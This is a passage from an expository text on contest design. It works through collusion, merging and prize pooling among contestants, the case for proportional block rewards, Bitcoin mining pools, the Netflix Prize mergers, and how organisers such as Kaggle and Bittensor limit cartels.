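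### Publishing the winner after each round

Defenders of the single prize can reply that secrecy need not last, because an organiser who runs a series of contests can publish each winning entry and let everyone start the next round from the best work so far. Subnet 9's old contest and several other subnets worked this way, with margins and delays to guard against people who merely copied the winner.

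Suppose a standard program scores 60, and Ana, Ben and Cleo each know a different trick that adds 5 points. In a single closed contest, the best entry scores 65. If Ana wins and the organiser publishes her program before holding another round, Ben can add his trick and score 70. If his program is published too, Cleo can reach 75 in a third round. Each person still competes for the whole prize in every round, and the organiser ends up with all three tricks in one program.

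Boudreau and Lakhani's mixed group gives this reply some support. Its members knew beforehand that their code would become public after a week, but almost as many took part as in the closed group. Their best program scored 83 against 71, and their median score was the highest of the three groups. They had competed for the first week's prizes before anyone could see their code, so publication did not cost them that money.

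But that experiment opened everybody's code, and progress is slower under a rule that covers only the winner. In the example, publishing all three programs after the first round would let someone reach 75 in the second round instead of the third. A winner-only rule also keeps unsuccessful attempts private, so the next group of entrants may repeat them. Holding a contest does not guarantee publication either. The winner of the Ansari X Prize, a public contest for private spaceflight, kept ownership of the winning technology. An organiser who wants later entrants to build on the result therefore has to write publication into the rules before anyone starts work.

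## Collusion, merging and prize pooling

Contestants who cooperate can produce a better entry, but they can also agree to compete less. Suppose Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev are competing for $100,000. They could coordinate in three ways:

- They could all do as little work as possible and let chance pick the winner.
- Some of them could merge their work into one entry.
- They could enter separately and promise to share the prize.

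A rule is collusion-proof if no group gains by merging or coordinating and sharing the proceeds. The organiser loses if contestants agree to do little work, but may gain if they merge and their joint entry is better than their separate ones would have been.

### Agreeing to do little work

In a lottery contest for $100,000, four equally able entrants each spend $18,750 in equilibrium and make an average profit of $6,250. If all four agreed to do nothing, each would have a one-in-four chance of winning, worth $25,000 on average. But any one of them could then win for certain with an hour's effort, gaining almost $75,000 by breaking the agreement, so it collapses unless something enforces it.

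Repetition can enforce it. Suppose the four meet in the same contest again and again, and after each round there is a probability δ of another. They agree that if anyone works, they will all go back to competing for good. If Ana keeps the agreement, she makes $25,000 a round. If she breaks it, she makes $100,000 once and $6,250 a round afterwards. Keeping it is at least as good if

25,000/(1 − δ) ≥ 100,000 + 6,250 · δ/(1 − δ),

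which means that δ must be at least 0.8. With n entrants it must be at least n/(n + 1), as Brookins and Jindapon (2024) show in *Collusion in Large Contests*. That is 67 percent with two entrants and 99 percent with 100.

Entrants who expect fewer rounds can settle for a milder agreement. If the chance of another round is only 50 percent, the four can still agree to spend $6,750 each instead of $18,750. Ana gains less by breaking this agreement, because she has to outspend people who are doing some work.

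Luck can also help sustain an agreement. *Tacit Collusion in Repeated Contests with Noise* (Boudreau and Shunda, 2015) studies a lottery contest in which everyone has some chance of winning without any effort. Suppose the organiser gives each of the four entrants ten free raffle tickets and sells more for $1,000 each. If the others buy none, Ana's best way to cheat is to buy about 15, which gives her only a 45 percent chance of winning. The agreement then survives if the chance of another round is at least 38 percent. A larger prize makes the agreement harder to sustain, because the same free tickets do less to deter cheating.

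Boudreau and Shunda contrast this with earlier work by Sherrill Shaffer and Jason Shogren, who found that noise makes collusion harder. Shaffer and Shogren used a formula in which the slightest effort wins if nobody else makes any. With that formula, noise doesn't reduce the temptation to cheat, but it makes the competition that follows less intense, which weakens the punishment for cheating.

All these calculations assume that entrants can see how much work the others did. In a real contest they may see only the scores, and a high score could come from luck. The agreement also breaks down if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to hold back in that round, so cheating in the round before it carries no penalty, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

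### Auctions that protect a cartel

In some auctions, a cartel can be stable even if the bidders meet only once. Robinson (1985), in *Collusion and the Choice of Auction*, showed that cartels are stable in open ascending auctions but not in sealed auctions where the highest bidder pays their own bid. Economists usually extend the stability result to second-price auctions, where bidders face a similar choice.

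Suppose again that an item is worth $90,000 to Ana, $70,000 to Ben and $40,000 to Cleo, and that they agree to let Ana have it cheaply. In a second-price auction, Ana bids $90,000 and the others bid nothing, so she pays nothing. If Ben broke the agreement and outbid her, he would pay $90,000 and lose $20,000. In a first-price auction, Ana has to bid low to benefit from the agreement. If she bids $1,000, Ben can bid $1,100 and gain $68,900.

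Collusion in a contest is more like collusion in the first-price auction. In the second-price auction, Ana's high bid deters cheating and costs her nothing unless somebody challenges her. In a contest, she could deter cheating only by doing the work that the agreement was meant to avoid.

### Collusion in the laboratory

Hinloopen and Onderstal (2010), in *Collusion and the Choice of Auction*, tested Robinson's argument with groups of three students, who bid 40 times for an item worth 10 points to each of them. In some sessions they could form a cartel before each auction. The computer then chose a winner, who paid each of the others 2.5 points, but nobody had to keep to the agreement.

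Contrary to the theory, students were about as keen to form cartels in both formats, with 87 percent in favour in ascending auctions and 91 percent in first-price auctions. Over the first 35 rounds, 18 percent of those who had agreed not to bid bid anyway in ascending auctions and 34 percent in first-price auctions, a difference that could be due to chance. But fewer first-price cartels formed in the last five rounds, and in the last two, somebody always cheated. There was no such change in ascending auctions, where cartels that held together also paid lower prices.

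Side payments can make collusion work even in a single auction. In *Collusion through Communication in Auctions* (Agranov and Yariv, 2017), pairs of bidders who could chat beforehand paid only somewhat less than bidders who could not. When the winner could also send money to the loser afterwards, the price was zero in over 70 percent of auctions. Although these payments were voluntary, winners who got the item for almost nothing gave away 44 percent of their gain on average. First-price and second-price auctions were equally vulnerable to collusion, which suggests that trust can replace the enforcement that Robinson's argument requires.

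The evidence from contests is similar. Harbring (2006, *The effect of communication in incentive systems*) found that people in tournaments tended to cheat on each other when they could exchange only limited messages, but cooperated stably when they could send emails. Sutter and Strassmair (2007, *Communication, cooperation and collusion in team tournaments*) found that chat within a team raised effort, while chat between rival teams lowered it.

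Repetition also helps contestants collude, though less than theory allows. *Indefinitely repeated contests* (2021) reports that people spent less when they expected more rounds, but the effect weakened as they gained experience. They also spent less when the end was uncertain than when the number of rounds was fixed. In the longer treatments, experienced players cooperated less when they shared the prize in proportion to spending than when one person won the whole prize.

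Brookins and Jindapon ran lottery contests with four players and a prize of 120 units. In a one-round contest, the equilibrium is for each player to spend 22.5 units. Players spent about 11 units less when the chance of another round was 80 percent than when it was 50 percent. But the preliminary estimates of spending over time never fell below about 24 units at 80 percent and 32 at 50 percent. Repetition seems to have reduced overspending without leading players to agree to spend nothing.

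### Merging to become the largest

Merging can be profitable even when nobody reduces their effort. Suppose three miners on a blockchain have computing power of 3, 2 and 2 units, and the whole reward goes to the one with the most. The two smaller miners get nothing if they stay separate, but if they merge, they have 4 units against 3 and can split the whole reward. Under proportional sharing, they gain nothing by merging, because they get 4/7 of the reward between them either way.

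The merger that beats the largest miner isn't stable either. The largest miner, with 3 units, can offer one of the merged miners 60 percent of the reward to switch sides, which leaves 40 percent for itself. The miner left out can then offer the largest miner half. Any two of the three can beat the third, so however they divide the reward, two of them could both get more by merging.

In the talk *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, Roughgarden used largest-takes-all to show why a rule needs more than Sybil-proofness. The largest miner never gains by splitting into smaller accounts, but everyone has a reason to join a pool that has 51 percent of the computing power and is therefore guaranteed the reward. On a blockchain such as Bitcoin, this is also a security problem, because whoever controls most of the computing power can rewrite the record of transactions.

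### Why proportional sharing is unique

Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, asked which rules resist both splitting and merging. They took each miner's computing power as given and listed the properties, or axioms, that a rule should have:

- It never charges miners.
- It pays out the whole reward.
- It treats miners according to their computing power and not their names.
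- It is Sybil-proof.
- It is collusion-proof.

They proved that if miners are risk-neutral, only proportional sharing has all five. The proof builds up from the smallest miners. With a total of 7 units, it works as follows:

1. If seven miners have one unit each, the rule must treat them alike, so each gets 1/7.
2. Now suppose one miner has 2 units and five have one. If the larger miner got more than 2/7, two of the miners in step 1 would gain by merging. If it got less than 2/7, it would gain by splitting into two accounts. It must therefore get exactly 2/7, and the others share the rest equally.
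3. The same comparison settles the payments each time another miner has more than one unit, until it reaches the case of 3, 2 and 2.

The table compares this rule with others for miners with 3, 2 and 2 units.

| How the organiser pays | Shares of the reward | What the smaller two get, separate and merged | Sybil-proof | Collusion-proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the largest | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 100% | Yes | No |
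| In proportion to squared power | 53%, 24%, 24% | 47%, 64% | Yes | No |
| In proportion to power | 43%, 29%, 29% | 57%, 57% | Yes | Yes |
| In proportion to the square root of power | 38%, 31%, 31% | 62%, 54% | No | Yes |
| The same to every account | 33%, 33%, 33% | 67%, 50% | No | Yes |

Rules that give large miners more than a proportional share of the reward encourage merging, and rules that favour small miners encourage splitting. Largest-takes-all is the extreme case of favouring large miners.

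More rules become possible if the organiser can keep part of the reward. Chen and colleagues proved that the organiser must still divide what it pays out in proportion to computing power, and that the fraction it pays out must not fall as total power rises. If it did, a miner working alone could earn more by switching off some machines.

This second theorem needs a stricter version of collusion-proofness, under which a merger counts as a successful collusion if some members gain and none lose. Suppose a rule gives a miner with more than half of the power its proportional share and gives the others nothing. With powers of 4, 2 and 1, the largest miner gets 4/7. If all three merge and share proportionally, the largest still gets 4/7 and the other two get 2/7 and 1/7 instead of nothing. The rule satisfies the weaker version, which counts only mergers in which everyone gains, but not the stricter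 one.

### When miners dislike risk

A miner earns the same on average from Bitcoin's lottery as from a fixed proportional share of each reward, but a risk-averse miner prefers the fixed share.

Suppose satisfaction from money is again the square root of the dollar amount, and the reward is $100,000. A miner with 2 of the 7 units has a 2/7 chance of winning alone, which gives an expected satisfaction of about 90. If the two smaller miners merge, each has a 4/7 chance of $50,000, which gives about 128.

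Chen and colleagues proved that no other lottery solves this problem. If miners are risk-averse, every symmetric rule that pays at most one random winner is open to false identities or collusion, unless it never pays anyone. Suppose a miner with two units wins with probability p, and two separate miners with one unit each would each win with probability q. If the rule is sybil-proof, 2q is at most p, because otherwise the larger miner would split into two identities. But then the two small miners can merge and split the reward equally. Each exchanges a chance q of the whole reward for a chance of at least 2q of half of it, which any risk-averse miner prefers.

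The theorem does not cover rules that pay several people at once. If the organiser pays each miner a fixed proportional share of the reward, nobody bears any risk, and all five properties hold again. Chen and colleagues describe how a blockchain could do this by recording solutions to an easier version of the puzzle, which turn up much more often, and dividing the reward according to how many each miner found. A lottery would still choose who adds the next block of transactions. A winner-takes-all contest would have to give up its single prize to use this solution. If the contestants are risk-seeking, however, the proportional lottery is collusion-proof.

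### How mining pools work

Most Bitcoin miners join a pool, whose members combine their computing power and share what they win. Suppose a miner has one-millionth of all the computing power, a new block appears every ten minutes, and each is worth $300,000. Working alone, the miner would win one block every 19 years on average. The table shows the miner's income for one year, ignoring fees.

| | Average income | Standard deviation | Chance of earning nothing |
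|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | $15,800 | $68,800 | 95% |
| In a pool with 1% of all power | $15,800 | $690 | Almost 0% |
| In a pool with 10% of all power | $15,800 | $220 | Almost 0% |
| In a pool with 40% of all power | $15,800 | $110 | Almost 0% |

Members of a pool report "shares", which are near-solutions to the puzzle, so that the pool can tell how much work each of them did. In *Incentive Compatibility of Bitcoin Mining Pool Reward Functions*, Schrijvers, Bonneau and colleagues found that when a pool divides each reward in proportion to shares, a member can gain by delaying the report of a full solution. Suppose Ana has half of a pool's power, but the other members find the first three shares. Ana then finds a full solution, which counts as the fourth share. If she reports it now, she gets a quarter of the reward. If she waits for one more share, she will have two of five half the time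 and one of five otherwise, which averages 30 percent. She has a reason to wait, although another pool might win the block in the meantime.

Paying a fixed amount per share removes that reason, but a run of bad luck could bankrupt the pool's operator. Schrijvers and colleagues proposed a compromise. If a solution takes 1,000 shares on average, each share earns a thousandth of the reward, and whoever finds the solution gets what is left over. If it arrives after 400 shares, the finder gets an extra 60 percent of the reward. If it takes more than 1,000, the pool divides the reward in proportion to shares.

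In the table, a pool with 1 percent of the network's computing power already removes about 99 percent of the variation, so risk alone doesn't seem to justify enormous pools. In *Decentralized Mining in Centralized Pools* (2021), Lin William Cong, Zhiguo He and Jiasun Li found two further reasons why pools need not concentrate control. Miners can spread their power across several pools, and larger pools charge higher fees, so they attract proportionally fewer new miners and grow more slowly. The researchers' evidence from Bitcoin supported these predictions. But they also found that pools increase total mining. When mining is less risky, miners buy more computing power, and the network uses much more energy to produce the same number of coins.

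Mining can become concentrated even without pools, because some miners have lower costs. Garimidi and colleagues describe an example in which the cheapest miner pays 50 cents per unit of computing power, the next 67 cents, the next 75 cents, and so on. Only seven miners find it worthwhile to take part, and the one with the lowest costs does at least 43 percent of the mining.

### Sharing a prize without measuring work

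Mining pools share rewards according to work, but contestants who share a prize regardless of work have less reason to work. Suppose Ana and her three rivals sign a contract under which the winner of the $100,000 gives each of the others $10,000 and keeps $70,000. Winning is then worth only $60,000 more than losing. In a lottery contest, each person's spending falls from $18,750 to $11,250, and their average profit rises from $6,250 to $13,750.

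The contract therefore works like an agreement to do less, except that the contestants don't have to watch how hard the others work. They only need to be sure that the winner will pay, and they may not be if the agreement is illegal, because a court will not enforce it. Marshall and Marx (2009), in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, describe a US government timber sale in 1985 at which three companies agreed that one of them, Astoria Plywood, would win and share the logs. Astoria won but the others never got their logs, and the head of one of those companies became the government's main witness at the trial.

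### The Netflix Prize

Merging helped the organiser of the Netflix Prize. BellKor, a team that began at AT&T's research laboratories, won the 2007 progress prize with predictions 8.43 percent more accurate than Netflix's own. Robert Bell, Yehuda Koren and Chris Volinsky explained in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Prize* (2007) that this entry blended 107 sets of predictions. In 2008 BellKor joined with BigChaos, two Austrian researchers, and reached 9.44 percent. The combined team passed the 10 percent threshold in June 2009, after merging with Pragmatic Theory, two engineers from Montreal, to form BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos.

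Blending works because different models make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Suppose two teams are each 9.5 percent more accurate than Netflix's own system, and their errors have a correlation of 0.97. Averaging their predictions cuts the typical error by a further 0.75 percent. The blend is then about 10.2 percent more accurate than Netflix's system, which is enough to qualify for the prize that neither team would have won alone.

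The other leading teams responded in the final 30 days by merging into The Ensemble, which lost only on the tie-break. Netflix got the combined work of several teams for the same $1 million it would have paid a single person. It also benefited from having two coalitions, because the leading teams would have had no reason to improve further if they had all merged into one as soon as they reached 10 percent.

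The threat of a rival coalition may matter as much as the quality of the blend, so an organiser has reason to welcome the first few mergers more than the last one.

### Telling a collaboration from a cartel

A merger is a collaboration if the joint entry is better than the members could have produced apart, but closer to a cartel if its main effect is to remove a competitor. Suppose Ben and Cleo merge in the four-person lottery contest and are no more able together than either was alone. Total spending falls from $75,000 to $66,667 because only three entrants remain, so the organiser loses.

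But Ben and Cleo lose too, making $11,111 between them compared with $12,500 when they competed separately. Ana and Dev gain, with profits rising from $6,250 to $11,111 each. In this model, two of three entrants would gain by merging, raising their joint profit from $22,222 to $25,000, but two out of any larger number would not. Huck, Konrad and Müller (2000), in *Merger in Contests*, found more generally that the profit from a merger depends on the number of contestants, how sharply the contest rewards effort, and how the contest works afterwards.

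This is consistent with the theorem that merging makes no difference under proportional sharing, because Chen and colleagues held everyone's computing power fixed, while here everyone adjusts their effort after the merger. The calculation also suggests that two teams that merge in a large contest usually expect to produce a better entry, since reducing competition would mostly help the other contestants.

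If two teammates meet in an early round of a knockout contest, one can give way so that the other saves energy for the final. Chen and Jin (2023), in *Elimination contests with collusive team players*, found that such collusion always makes the contest less fair but can either hurt or benefit the organiser, depending on how much extra effort raises the chance of winning a round. The organiser can influence the result by deciding whether teammates meet early or late.

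### What organisers can do

The organiser can allow mergers but limit them. Kaggle's usual rules cap teams at five people and stop mergers about a week before the final deadline. Two teams cannot merge if together they have already made more submissions than one team could have made by then, which prevents people from using a merger to get extra attempts at the test. Kaggle also forbids people on different teams from sharing code privately, but they can publish it for everyone.

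A merger deadline prevents the leading teams from combining too late for others to respond. But it can also prevent useful mergers, because teams may not learn whose methods complement theirs until late in the contest. The Ensemble could not have formed under a rule that banned mergers in the final weeks.

Other measures make it harder for contestants to keep an agreement to slack off. With a minimum standard, such as the 10 percent improvement Netflix required, contestants who all do nothing win nothing. Open entry lets any newcomer take the prize from a group that is holding back. The organiser can also hide the list of entrants and the ranking until the end, so that cartel members cannot easily check on each other.

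Marshall and Marx found that hiding bidders' identities can weaken a cartel in another way. If a member can win under a second name, the others may not know who owes them money. Bidders normally use false identities to cheat the organiser, but here a member can use one to cheat the cartel.

Hidden identities can backfire, however, if the rules require a minimum number of entrants. Marshall and Marx examined Russian oil and gas lease auctions, which required at least two registered bidders. Many auctions with exactly two registered bidders ended after a single bid, and many of the companies in them never won a lease. The second bidder often appears to have registered only to meet the requirement. Secrecy also makes it easier for a dishonest organiser to favour someone, though automated judging reduces that risk.

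None of these measures helps if the judges collude with contestants. On Bittensor's subnets, the judges are validators, and each one's influence over the scores depends on its stake, the amount of the network's currency backing it. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined all 64 subnets active up to February 2025 and found that in more than half, fewer than 1 percent of accounts held a majority of the stake. This shows how few people would have to collude, but not whether anybody did. Lui and Sun proposed capping the stake that counts for any one account, but holders could easily evade a cap by spreading their stake over several accounts, unless the network could tell who owned them.
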